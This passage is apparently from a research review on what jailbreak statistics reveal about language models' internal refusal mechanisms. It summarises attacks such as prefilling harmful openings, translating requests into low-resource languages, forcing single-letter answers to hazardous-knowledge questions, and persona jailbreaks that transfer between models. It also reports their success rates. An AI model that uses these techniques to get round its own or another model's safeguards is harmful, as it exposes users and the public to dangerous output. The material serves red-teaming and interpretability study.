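| Adversarial suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Qi and colleagues point out that KL divergence measures the size of a change but not whether it makes the model safer, which is why the attack rates matter here. The experiment is good evidence that shallow training caused much of the weakness to harmful openings. It is less conclusive about adversarial suffixes, which still worked on 18% to 19% of requests. Ordinary refusals made up the other half of the training cases and may also have contributed to the improvement.

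In a further experiment, Qi and colleagues protected the opening tokens instead, by penalising changes to the model's predictions during fine-tuning, most heavily for the first five tokens. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9% without the penalty, but only to 4.6% with it.

### Whether recognition of harm is shallow too

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why training concentrates on the opening of the answer. When a model is trained to predict a token to which it currently gives probability $p$, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. A base model gives "I cannot" a low probability as a reply to a harmful request, so the gradient there is large. Once the refusal has begun, the base model already gives the rest of it a high probability, so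 the gradient is smaller.

The proof assumes that the later tokens become almost certain. In the two Llama base models measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, which would halve the push rather than remove it. The explanation is plausible, but the measurements support a weaker version than the proof describes.

Lyu and colleagues also found that a short harmful passage placed partway through a refusal could make a model continue harmfully, even after many tokens of refusing. The first few tokens therefore don't settle the rest of the answer. The model tends to continue whatever it started most recently, both at the opening and later in the answer.

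The weakness to harmful openings persists in more recent models. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that starting a reply with 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens. With the kind of training Qi and colleagues proposed, the weakness appeared later in the reply. A Gemma model trained this way still refused 47% to 61% of requests after 500 harmful tokens, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version.

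After they had begun to answer, the models still had the information they needed to refuse, but they weren't using it. A tester who saw only these rates might conclude instead that the models had stopped noticing harm. Zhang and colleagues inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and read the activations there. Linear probes distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy, and the difference became clearer as the reply grew longer. Letting the model continue from the inserted tokens often restored its refusal, in over 95% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.

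In DeepSeek's model, inserting the tokens restored refusals less reliably, although the probe still detected nearly all the harmful replies. A probe can therefore find information that has little effect on the model's decision. But for the models that did resume refusing, there is strong evidence that they still recognised harm when they weren't refusing.

The depth of the effect also depends on training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged order of training examples and measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens. Between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. In *ShallowDefend*, a model learned to assess the conversation and record a decision before replying, and the change from training was greatest near that decision. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that training on written safety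 reasoning also changes where refusal builds up across the layers. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal rose gradually through the network after this training but peaked in the middle layers after ordinary fine-tuning. Results from Llama-2 may therefore not hold for a model with different training.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in one small reasoning model, the opening that mattered was that of the chain of thought. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) instead found a critical point at the end of the reasoning. In several poorly protected models, a probe for refusal gave high readings throughout the chain of thought, then low ones at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-protected models showed little or no drop.

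The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it may partly have measured harmfulness. But Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, and disabling about 3% of the heads reduced attack success below 10%. In these models, something actively suppressed refusal just before the answer began. An outsider who read only the final answer would see a compliant opening and could easily conclude that the model had never been inclined to refuse.

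### The language of the request

Models often refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful requests from English into 13 other languages and sent all 14 versions to three chat models. These are some of the rates at which the models complied:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
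|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

A natural explanation is that safety training, most of it in English, created a refusal mechanism for English and weaker ones, or none, for other languages. This would be a case of mismatched generalization. If so, removing the refusal direction computed from English requests should leave refusals in other languages mostly intact.

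Removing the direction computed from English requests greatly increased compliance in every language in which the models normally refused. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked just as well, typically raising compliance to around 90% or more. Adding a direction lowered compliance across languages. With the English one added, Gemma's compliance fell to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

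This is strong evidence that the models use a shared mechanism to refuse in different languages. But Wang and colleagues computed each direction only from harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse, so the result does less to explain why a model fails to refuse others.

To explain why compliance differed between languages, the researchers measured how clearly each model's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They used the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when each request lies near its own group and far from the other, and about 0 when the groups overlap. In Llama the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German, which fits the idea that a weaker distinction leads to weaker refusal. But the score for Yoruba was 0.32, higher than for German, even though Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen showed the same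 reversal.

Poor separation alone therefore can't explain the differences between languages. A model could separate harmful requests from harmless ones well and still fail to refuse the harmful ones if both groups were too low on the refusal signal. Suppose it refuses whenever the signal exceeds 3. In English, harmful requests might average 5 and harmless ones 1, while in another language they average 2 and −2. The gap is 4 in both languages, but the model would answer most of the harmful requests in the second language.

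In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) sorted 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available. They paired 385 harmful requests with harmless ones of similar structure, then altered each pair in four ways, including full translation and a change of script. Under full translation, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 8% in the tier with the most training data to over 70% in the two with the least. The effects of changing the script varied widely, with a success rate of 99% for Korean on Llama and 0% for Yoruba on Qwen.

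Some of the highest success rates may reflect confusion rather than compliance. Ifebi and colleagues counted any coherent reply as a success unless the judge classified it as a refusal, and they tested coherence by checking the reply's language, characters and length, but not whether it addressed the request.

The activation measurements are more informative. In the top three tiers, probes given one harmful and one harmless request identified the harmful one at least 85% of the time, even in languages where attacks often succeeded. But the activations in those languages didn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes approached chance in the later layers, so the model may barely have represented the harm.

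This account fits the results of Wang and colleagues. The languages share a refusal mechanism, but it receives a weak signal in some and almost none in others. Ifebi and colleagues also found that when they kept only the harm-related part of the activations, separation fell from tier to tier, without the reversal for Yoruba. Overall separation is probably a poor measure because it includes differences that don't affect refusal.

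Other parts of the account are less certain. Ifebi and colleagues measured activations only for full translations, so they inferred their explanations for the other three alterations from success rates. They also report that the harm-related directions for the lowest tier are almost perpendicular to those for English. This is weaker evidence than the probe results, because noisy estimates also tend to look perpendicular in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

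### The format of the answer

Some safety tests use multiple-choice questions, and models rarely refuse these. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which 14 models broke their policies more often when harmful requests came as forced choices. Epifantsev and colleagues looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

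The experiment used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question appeared both in its original form, with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, and as an open question. For the open versions, 23% of the questions were reworded to read naturally, with their content unchanged.

When asked the open-ended versions repeatedly, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. Both almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they usually refused in open-ended form. Their multiple-choice accuracy hardly depended on how often they had refused the open-ended version, so the models were using knowledge in the multiple-choice format that they declined to give in the open-ended one.

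This comparison changed two things at once, since the original format included both the options and the letter instruction. Epifantsev and colleagues separated them using 154 questions that Llama mostly refused as open-ended questions but answered correctly as multiple choice. They used the probability that the reply would begin with "I" as a proxy for refusal, because "I" was the first token of 99.5% of Llama's refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies. With the options but no letter instruction, this probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction anywhere in the prompt reduced it to about 0.05, so the instruction removed most of the refusal that remained with the options alone.

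Llama's internal refusal signal was weaker when questions were multiple-choice than when they were open. At layer 11, the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for the open versions of questions it usually refused, and about 0.035 for the multiple-choice versions. Harmless questions scored about 0.03. This suggests that the lack of room for an apology in a single-letter answer isn't the whole explanation, since that alone might stop the model from expressing the signal without weakening it.

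Epifantsev and colleagues also tracked the most probable token at each layer. The probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in the multiple-choice format, while the probability of "I" grew gradually from about layer 11 in the open format. They suggest that choosing a letter quickly suppresses the refusal, which forms more slowly.

To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. This is some evidence of competition, but "I" was still only a tenth as likely as it was without the letter instruction. Part of the increase may also have occurred simply because probabilities add up to one, so a less likely letter leaves more probability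 for other tokens.

The order of the layers is a bigger problem for the proposed explanation. The refusal signal was already weak at layer 11, but the letter emerged only at layers 15 to 18, and the heads that the researchers disabled are in layers 24 to 31. Later layers can't affect earlier ones while the model reads a prompt. Choosing a letter may help keep refusal down, but something earlier must have weakened the signal, perhaps the model's processing of the instruction.

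The results for Qwen are less clear. The letter instruction had a similar effect on Qwen's behaviour, but the difference in refusal signal was small and based on few refused questions. Disabling attention heads did not restore refusal, so the causal evidence about those heads comes only from Llama.

### Measuring when refusal is lost

Testers who can't read activations can sometimes get more than the final answer. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, introduced temporal logit observability, a grey-box method that follows the balance between refusal and compliance as a model writes. It uses logits, the scores that a model turns into token probabilities. At each step $t$, the method calculates

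$$S_t = \text{average score of compliance tokens} - \text{average score of refusal tokens}$$

The tokens come from fixed lists of English words and phrases typical of compliance or refusal. A positive $S_t$ means the model is leaning towards compliance, and a negative one means it is leaning towards refusal. $S_0$ measures this leaning before the reply begins.

Park and colleagues tested four open-weight models against three types of attack, with 60 harmful requests for each combination. In 40.0% of failed attacks, the model leaned towards compliance before replying but, on average, towards refusal while writing the reply. This happened in only 7.7% of successful attacks. The timing of the first move towards refusal ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 78% of the time. Checking replies for refusal phrases did so 75% of the time, so the method's main advantage is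 that it shows when the balance between compliance and refusal shifts.

Comparing models' scores can reveal differences that attack success rates don't show. A nested-fiction attack worked on 55.0% of requests to Llama and 58.3% of those to Qwen. Park and colleagues put the models' scores on a common scale, where 0 matches the average for harmful requests under the attack and 1 matches harmless requests in the same format. While writing successful replies, Llama scored 0.84 and Qwen scored 0.31, so Llama's replies looked much more like ordinary helpful ones than Qwen's did.

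The size of this difference is uncertain. Park and colleagues combined it with the scores before the reply and estimated a single distance between the models of 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.03. A distance can't be negative, so noise alone would also produce a positive value. Qwen's scores were also not reliably different from zero. The comparison does more to show that the method can suggest differences worth investigating than to show that these two models fail in different ways.

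Park and colleagues also checked the method against activations. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack, $S_t$ moved as expected relative to the refusal direction. The agreement was strong for Llama and moderate for Mistral and Gemma. The method failed on Qwen, where the relationship was reversed for two of the three attacks and averaged about zero. They attribute the failure to the fixed word lists, and lists adapted to the model recovered more of the signal. But an auditor with only grey-box access would have had no activations with which to detect the failure.

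The method also needs the scores of specific tokens, and Park and colleagues found that the 20 most likely tokens at each step were not enough. Its word lists are in English, so it would need further work before it could be used for the language contrast. It would suit the multiple-choice contrast better, where comparing its results on the same question with and without the letter instruction could show whether the model ever leans towards refusal.

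### Where behaviour pointed to the right mechanism

Behavioural tests were most informative about internal safety mechanisms when researchers changed the opening of the answer. Qi and colleagues could make base models refuse and chat models comply by changing the first few tokens of the answer, and divergence measurements then showed that training had its largest effect on those tokens. It would be a mistake to infer from this that the models recognise harm only at the start of a reply.

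The first behavioural comparison of answer formats was misleading because it combined two changes, adding answer options and an instruction to reply with a letter. Testing them separately showed that the instruction was the trigger, and a tester with only black-box access could have found much the same by counting refusals. The behaviour suggested that the instruction merely leaves no room for a refusal, but Llama's activations showed that the refusal signal was already weak before the reply began.

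Large gaps in attack success between languages wrongly suggested separate refusal mechanisms, since a direction from one language controlled refusal in the others. The language of a request affects many steps before refusal, and a failure at any of them could produce the same gap. Even if harmless requests show that the model understands a language, a shared refusal mechanism could still receive too weak a signal in that language, and success rates alone would not reveal this.

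## What comparisons between models show

A tester can also send the same prompts to several models. A jailbreak transfers if it works on a model other than the one it first worked on. When many jailbreaks transfer between two models, the models may represent requests in similar ways or refuse through similar mechanisms. If that inference were reliable, a researcher who had found a shared gate in an open-weight model could send the same jailbreaks to a closed model and, if the results matched, conclude that the closed model has a shared gate too.

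### Transfer between 20 open-weight models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer more often between models that are more similar internally. They used 20 open-weight chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. A judge scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A jailbreak's strength on a model was its average score over the ten replies, and it succeeded if the highest-scoring reply got at least 0.5.

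For nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1, so a single reply per prompt could easily have made luck look like a difference between models.

To measure internal similarity, Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activation at each prompt's last token, about 80% of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of neighbour pairs for two models, the similarity is

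$$\frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

For example, if the models agree on 60 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. The measure can compare models whose activations have different lengths.

The researchers defined transfer from a source model to a target model as the probability that a jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source does not predict success on the target, and 1 means it predicts success perfectly. They calculated this for all 380 ordered pairs of models, then averaged the two directions to get one value for each of the 190 unordered pairs.

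Very similar models never showed weak transfer, but dissimilar models sometimes showed strong transfer. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those six are versions of Llama 70B, so much of the trend could come from models in the same family resembling each other.

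The asymmetry makes it hard to infer similarity from transfer. Suppose 100 pairs of models divide as follows:

| | Strong transfer | Weak transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar activations | 20 | 0 |
| Less similar activations | 40 | 40 |

All 20 of the very similar pairs here have strong transfer, but so do 40 of the less similar ones. Observing strong transfer therefore raises the probability of high similarity from 20% to 33%. Weak transfer is more informative because it rules out high similarity.

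Even that conclusion may not hold for other kinds of models. A listener at Angell's talk pointed out that a model would have almost the same activations on harmless prompts just before and just after refusal training, but would refuse very differently. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible. The study did not include a pair like this, because all 20 models had already been through safety training.

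Dissimilar models can share jailbreaks because some requests are easy to get any model to answer, and some attacks are strong against almost every model. Either would push the transfer score above 0.5, and the score does not adjust for them.

Jailbreaks can transfer perfectly between two models even if their internals differ. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* for simple networks that turn an input into a vector and then take a weighted sum. Suppose one network turns a prompt into (2, 3) and gives both numbers a weight of 1, for an output of 5. For every prompt, a second network produces the first network's vector with the first number doubled and the second halved, and its weights are 0.5 and 2. It turns the same prompt into (4, 1.5), so its output is also 5. The two networks agree on every prompt, so any jailbreak that works on one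 works on the other. But adding (1, 0) to the vector inside each network raises the first network's output by 1 and the second's by only 0.5.

An attack on activations is a stricter test of similarity between models than an attack in text. Gupta and colleagues trained vectors that jailbroke one language model when placed before a request, then put the same vectors into other models with activations of the same length. The vectors rarely made those models more harmful unless their representations were closely aligned with the first model's. A tester with only black-box access cannot run this test.

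In a later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that persona jailbreaks transfer between models far more often than ciphers do. They suggest that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. Differences in comprehension could produce the same gap, since a cipher that a model with 70 billion parameters can read may be meaningless to one with 0.5 billion.

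### Making one model resemble another

A correlation across existing models can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to change the similarity. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher model's replies to harmless prompts, using a teacher from another family. They also trained the student on its own refusals to keep it from losing its safeguards. The student never saw the teacher's replies to harmful requests.

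In all three student-teacher pairs, the student's activations became more similar to the teacher's. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, for a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma teacher with 27 billion. Jailbreaks that were strong against the student also became more likely to work on the teacher, whether they came from the original set or were newly made for the student. These gains were larger for larger models.

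The teacher never changed, so each jailbreak in the original set worked on it as well as before. The transfer score for that set could rise only because different jailbreaks were now strong against the student. In an example from Angell's talk, one persona jailbreak initially scored almost 0.9 on the student, Qwen2.5-7B, while the teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, resisted it. After training, the student largely resisted it too. When a jailbreak that does not transfer drops out of the strong set in this way, the set's average transfer score rises.

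The experiment is good evidence that imitating a model's harmless replies can bring a student's weaknesses closer to the teacher's, but weaker evidence that similar activations are the cause. The training also changed the student's style and perhaps its general readiness to refuse, either of which could affect which jailbreaks work. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, but the transfer scores did not follow the same pattern. When a listener asked whether further training with any teacher might have made the student more robust, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell.

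### Placing models by their replies

Measuring the similarity of activations requires white-box access. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, instead compared 82 models from 24 providers by their replies alone. They sent each model the same prompts, called probes, and used a separate program to turn every reply into a vector, so that similar texts got similar vectors. The distance between models $i$ and $j$ over $m$ probes is

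$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m}\lVert \mu_{iq}-\mu_{jq}\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu_{iq}$ is the average vector for model $i$'s replies to probe $q$. The researchers then gave each model a position in a space of eight dimensions that preserved these distances as well as possible. They predicted a new model's attack success rate from its position and the known rates of other models.

The probes were 2,622 prompts from the MultiBreak benchmark, in 11 harmful categories and one harmless category. For the predictions, Helm and colleagues used the 79 models with complete data. They repeatedly chose 50 models at random, treated their success rates as known, and predicted the rates of the other 29.

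One test was to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models, scored so that 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.25. With five probes and a judge that checked for refusal phrases, the positions scored 0.67, while counting successes on the same probes scored 0.59. With 50 probes, a weighted combination of the two methods scored 0.94, but the count had 84% of the weight, so the positions added very little. The positions are most useful when a tester can run only a few probes.

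Helm and colleagues also compared their method with a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. For jailbreaks, it becomes

$$\log\frac{P_{iq}}{1-P_{iq}} = a_i - d_q$$

where $P_{iq}$ is the probability that model $i$ answers prompt $q$, $a_i$ is the model's overall readiness to answer harmful prompts, and $d_q$ is the prompt's difficulty. The Rasch model needs only successes and failures, not the text of the replies. With ten or more probes, it predicted success rates better than the positions did. Combining both with the simple count worked best. With five probes, the combination had an average error of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone.

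The Rasch model gives each model one number, which describes how it differs from other models. If developers who train heavily against fraud also tend to train heavily against weapons, that number will predict success rates well even if every model has a separate gate for each subject. The Rasch model's accuracy therefore does not show that a model has a single shared gate.

### Why the predictions do not reveal a mechanism

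Harmless prompts predicted attack success about as well as prompts from a typical harmful category. Helm and colleagues conclude that the positions capture a "general behavioral posture" rather than weaknesses in particular categories. A model's replies to harmless prompts can reveal who trained it, how cautious it is and how it phrases things, all of which may correlate with its resistance to jailbreaks. The replies could therefore predict attack success without containing information about how the model computes a refusal.

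The harmless probes may also have measured refusal fairly directly. They came from a jailbreak benchmark, and in a related test, the phrase check counted models as complying with only 73% of 100 harmless probes. A model that refuses many harmless prompts probably refuses many harmful ones too.

A model's provider explains part of the signal. With at least five probes, positions and simple counts together predicted a model's success rate better than the average for other models from the same provider did, so replies contain some information beyond the provider's name. Helm and colleagues found the same when they tested a defence that puts an example refusal before each prompt. A defence chosen for the nearest model lowered attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one chosen for another model from the same provider. With a language model as the judge, the gap was much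 smaller, at 22.1 points against 21.2.

Outside filters can also affect a model's position. Helm and colleagues found that the models formed roughly three clusters, one with only three models, all with unusually low attack success rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in this cluster with a success rate of 0%, but most of its refusals were short blocks from a content filter, so its position is little evidence of how refusal works inside the model.

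Large differences in behaviour, even predictable ones, don't imply that two systems have different safety circuits. The clearest evidence comes from Helm and colleagues, who gave Gemma 3 4B 100 different system prompts, covering things like tone, role and safety rules. The attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, although the weights were identical. The method also predicted these differences, with a score of 0.86 for identifying the most vulnerable quarter from 50 probes.

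### Models with a common starting point

Unrelated models differ in many ways. The Llama and Gemma models that Biroli compared, for example, differ in architecture, pre-training and safety training, and any of these could have caused the contrast between them. Comparing versions of one model removes much of this ambiguity. If the versions share a base model and differ only in later training, that training must have caused any reliable difference in attack success rates.

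In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues trained the same base models in three ways. The first used example replies, and the second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third trained the model to prefer good replies over bad ones, using a somewhat different set of prompts. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused |
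|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Example replies | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Example replies with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Preferences | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The two versions trained on example replies had similar attack success rates, and the small differences could be due to chance. Yet their refusal directions diverged, and MLPs in the late layers promoted refusal in the version without reasoning, while one of them strongly suppressed it in the version with reasoning. A tester who only counted successful jailbreaks would have missed these differences. Testing harmless requests as well would have shown that the two versions behave differently, but not what had changed inside them.

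Attack success rates on base models need careful interpretation because these models mostly continue text. Arditi and colleagues note that a base model may respond to a question with another question. A harmful reply also doesn't show that a jailbreak defeated a safeguard, because the model may not have had one.

White-box comparisons can help show what safety training adds. Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and compared them with activations in the corresponding base models. The similarity was already high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones. They concluded that safety training uses an existing representation instead of building a new one. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a direction computed from a base model generally fails to steer the trained versions. The two findings are compatible if the base model already distinguishes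 harmful requests from harmless ones, and training determines how that distinction leads to a refusal.

Fine-tuned models can also inherit weaknesses from the original model. *One Leak Away* (2025) used probes on the activations of Llama-2 7B Chat to predict which jailbreaks would work on models fine-tuned from it. The predictions were right about 75% of the time, even for a fine-tuned model that was not used to train the probes. The original model's activations therefore contain information about weaknesses that survive fine-tuning, which makes transfer between a model and its fine-tuned versions easier to explain than transfer between unrelated models.

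Outsiders can compare successive versions of a closed model by using the same prompts, judge and settings, but they usually cannot tell whether the developer changed the weights, the system prompt or a filter between versions. Changing the system prompt alone moved the attack success rate on Gemma 3 4B by up to 57 percentage points, so even a large drop after an update is not good evidence that new training has changed how the model refuses.

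## Why different internals can produce the same statistics

Two models could refuse through different mechanisms and still give the same replies, even to a tester with unlimited time and a perfect judge. Better testing would remove some of the uncertainty in attack statistics, such as that from small samples, inaccurate judges and unlabelled filters, but it wouldn't distinguish these two models. This problem is older than language models, and mathematicians and psychologists have worked out much of what an outside observer can and can't learn.

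### Machines that no experiment can tell apart

Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the state determines the output. An experimenter can choose the inputs and see the outputs but can't open the machine. If two machines give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, no such experiment can distinguish them, even if one has many more states than the other.

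Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, there are other machines that would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in another. For example, if a lock opens only after the right sequence of ten digits, a tester who has tried a million of the ten billion possible sequences without success can't tell it from a lock that never opens.

If the experimenter knows the maximum number of states a machine can have, and that it can get from any state to any other, some finite experiment will identify its behaviour completely. A language model on a computer is also a finite machine, but it has too many possible inputs for this to be practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

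### Different representations, same behaviour

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract descriptions. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could not settle the question. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that use it, and a change in the processes can compensate for a change in the representation.

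Suppose a theory has three processes. $E$ turns a stimulus into an internal representation, $T$ transforms that representation, and $D$ turns the result into a response. Now let $f$ translate every representation in this theory into a different format, with $f^{-1}$ translating back. A rival theory can use the processes $E^* = fE$, $T^* = fTf^{-1}$ and $D^* = Df^{-1}$. Reading from right to left, its response to any stimulus is

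$$D^*T^*E^* = (Df^{-1})(fTf^{-1})(fE) = DTE$$

The translations cancel, so the two theories always predict the same response.

In the experiment Anderson used as an example, people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of dots and rotates it in small steps until the letter is upright. In the description theory, the mind holds a list of lines and angles and changes one number, the angle of the whole letter, in equally small steps. If each step takes the same time in both theories, they predict the same answers and reaction times.

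A similar pair for refusal would be two models that compute the same two signals, one for fraud and one for weapons. The first model has two gates and refuses if the fraud signal is above 3 or the weapons signal is above 3. The second has one gate, which takes the larger of the two signals and refuses if it is above 3. These rules give the same result for every prompt, so no set of attacks could reveal whether a model has one gate or two. A researcher who could disable parts of the models could tell, because disabling the fraud gate in the first model would leave refusals about weapons intact, while disabling the only gate in the second would end all refusals.

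Anderson's argument holds only if the rival representation preserves every distinction that the original makes between stimuli. A theory that represents two stimuli identically can't predict different responses to them, so behaviour can rule out some theories. For example, if a model refuses a request in plain text but answers the same request in code, its refusal can't depend only on what the request means.

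Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One fallacy Hayes-Roth listed was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. This is a fair objection to the general claim, since theories proposed for independent reasons will rarely be exact translations of each other. But the two models above need no elaborate translation, and both are plausible designs.

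Anderson thought that psychologists should still test theories. An experiment that refutes a theory also refutes all its equivalents, including unknown ones. Anderson also limited the conclusion to cases without "decisive physiological data", which brain research seemed unlikely to provide. Researchers who study an open-weight model are better placed because they can record and change any activation.

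### When queries do reveal the internals

The inputs and outputs of some neural networks reveal nearly everything about their internals. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) recovered the weights of a network with 100,000 parameters from about three million queries, though only up to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that don't affect any output. For example, if a unit multiplies its input by 2, replaces negative results with zero, and passes the result on with a weight of 3, then changing the 2 to 6 and the 3 to 1 has no effect on the output. Reordering the units within a layer has no effect either. For most purposes these symmetries don't matter, because the network works in essentially the same way under all of them.

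The method required precise numerical outputs from a small network of a known design. Carlini and colleagues later extended part of the idea to commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), recovering the final layer of two small OpenAI models, again up to a symmetry. They needed information about token probabilities, which is grey-box access. They did not recover the earlier layers, where most of the computation behind refusal seems to happen, based on the evidence so far.

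A table of attack outcomes contains far less information. Suppose a tester runs 30 attacks on 100 requests and records whether each attempt succeeded. The table holds at most 3,000 bits, while the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 128 billion bits. If the tester publishes only each attack's success rate, 30 numbers remain. The two results on weight recovery also relied on inputs chosen to reveal information about the weights, whereas testers usually choose requests because they are harmful.

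A tester can still use a small table of attack results to answer a narrow question, such as whether a model has one gate or several. This doesn't require the weights, only prompts on which the two designs would behave differently. Whether such prompts exist depends on the designs. Even a tester who recovered all the weights would still have to find out how they produce a refusal.

### Double dissociation

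Neuropsychologists have long tried to infer the structure of the mind from patterns of failure, much as a tester might infer a model's safety mechanisms from the attacks that defeat it. If brain damage impairs one ability but spares another, this "single dissociation" is weak evidence that the abilities depend on separate systems. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares it to a damaged knee that allows normal walking but not running. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it.

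A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a well-known pair of patients with reading problems. One read all the regular and invented words but only 47% of the irregular words. The other read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. A natural explanation is that people have one system for known words and another for spelling rules, and that each patient had damage to a different system.

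A double dissociation in jailbreaks would be a role-play attack that succeeds on fraud but not on weapons, and an encoding attack that does the reverse. *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988) showed that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, so this pattern would not prove that the model has a separate gate for each subject.

A weaker form of the pattern is particularly easy to produce. Bullinaria explains that two tasks may depend on one resource in different ways, so that which task does better depends on how much of the resource remains. Suppose a mild attack succeeds on 30% of fraud requests and 10% of weapons requests, while a strong one succeeds on 60% and 80%. Fraud requests succeed more often under the mild attack, and weapons requests under the strong one. Yet one gate could explain this if both attacks weaken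 the same signal and success on weapons rises more steeply as the signal falls.

Some patients are worse at reading abstract words, and others are worse at reading concrete ones. Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) reproduced both patterns by damaging a trained neural network that converted written words into meanings and then into sounds. The network had no separate components for abstract and concrete words. Removing random connections near the spelling input mostly impaired reading of abstract words, while damage to the "clean-up" units, which help the network settle on a meaning, mostly impaired reading of concrete ones.

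Bullinaria disputes how much this proves. Concrete words had richer meanings than abstract words in Plaut's network and relied more on the clean-up units, so the two damaged parts of the network did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. On this view, the disagreement is largely about whether to call those parts modules. Bullinaria's simulations suggest that double dissociations often arise in small networks because single units have too much influence, and that they disappear in larger networks if researchers control for how often each item appeared in training.

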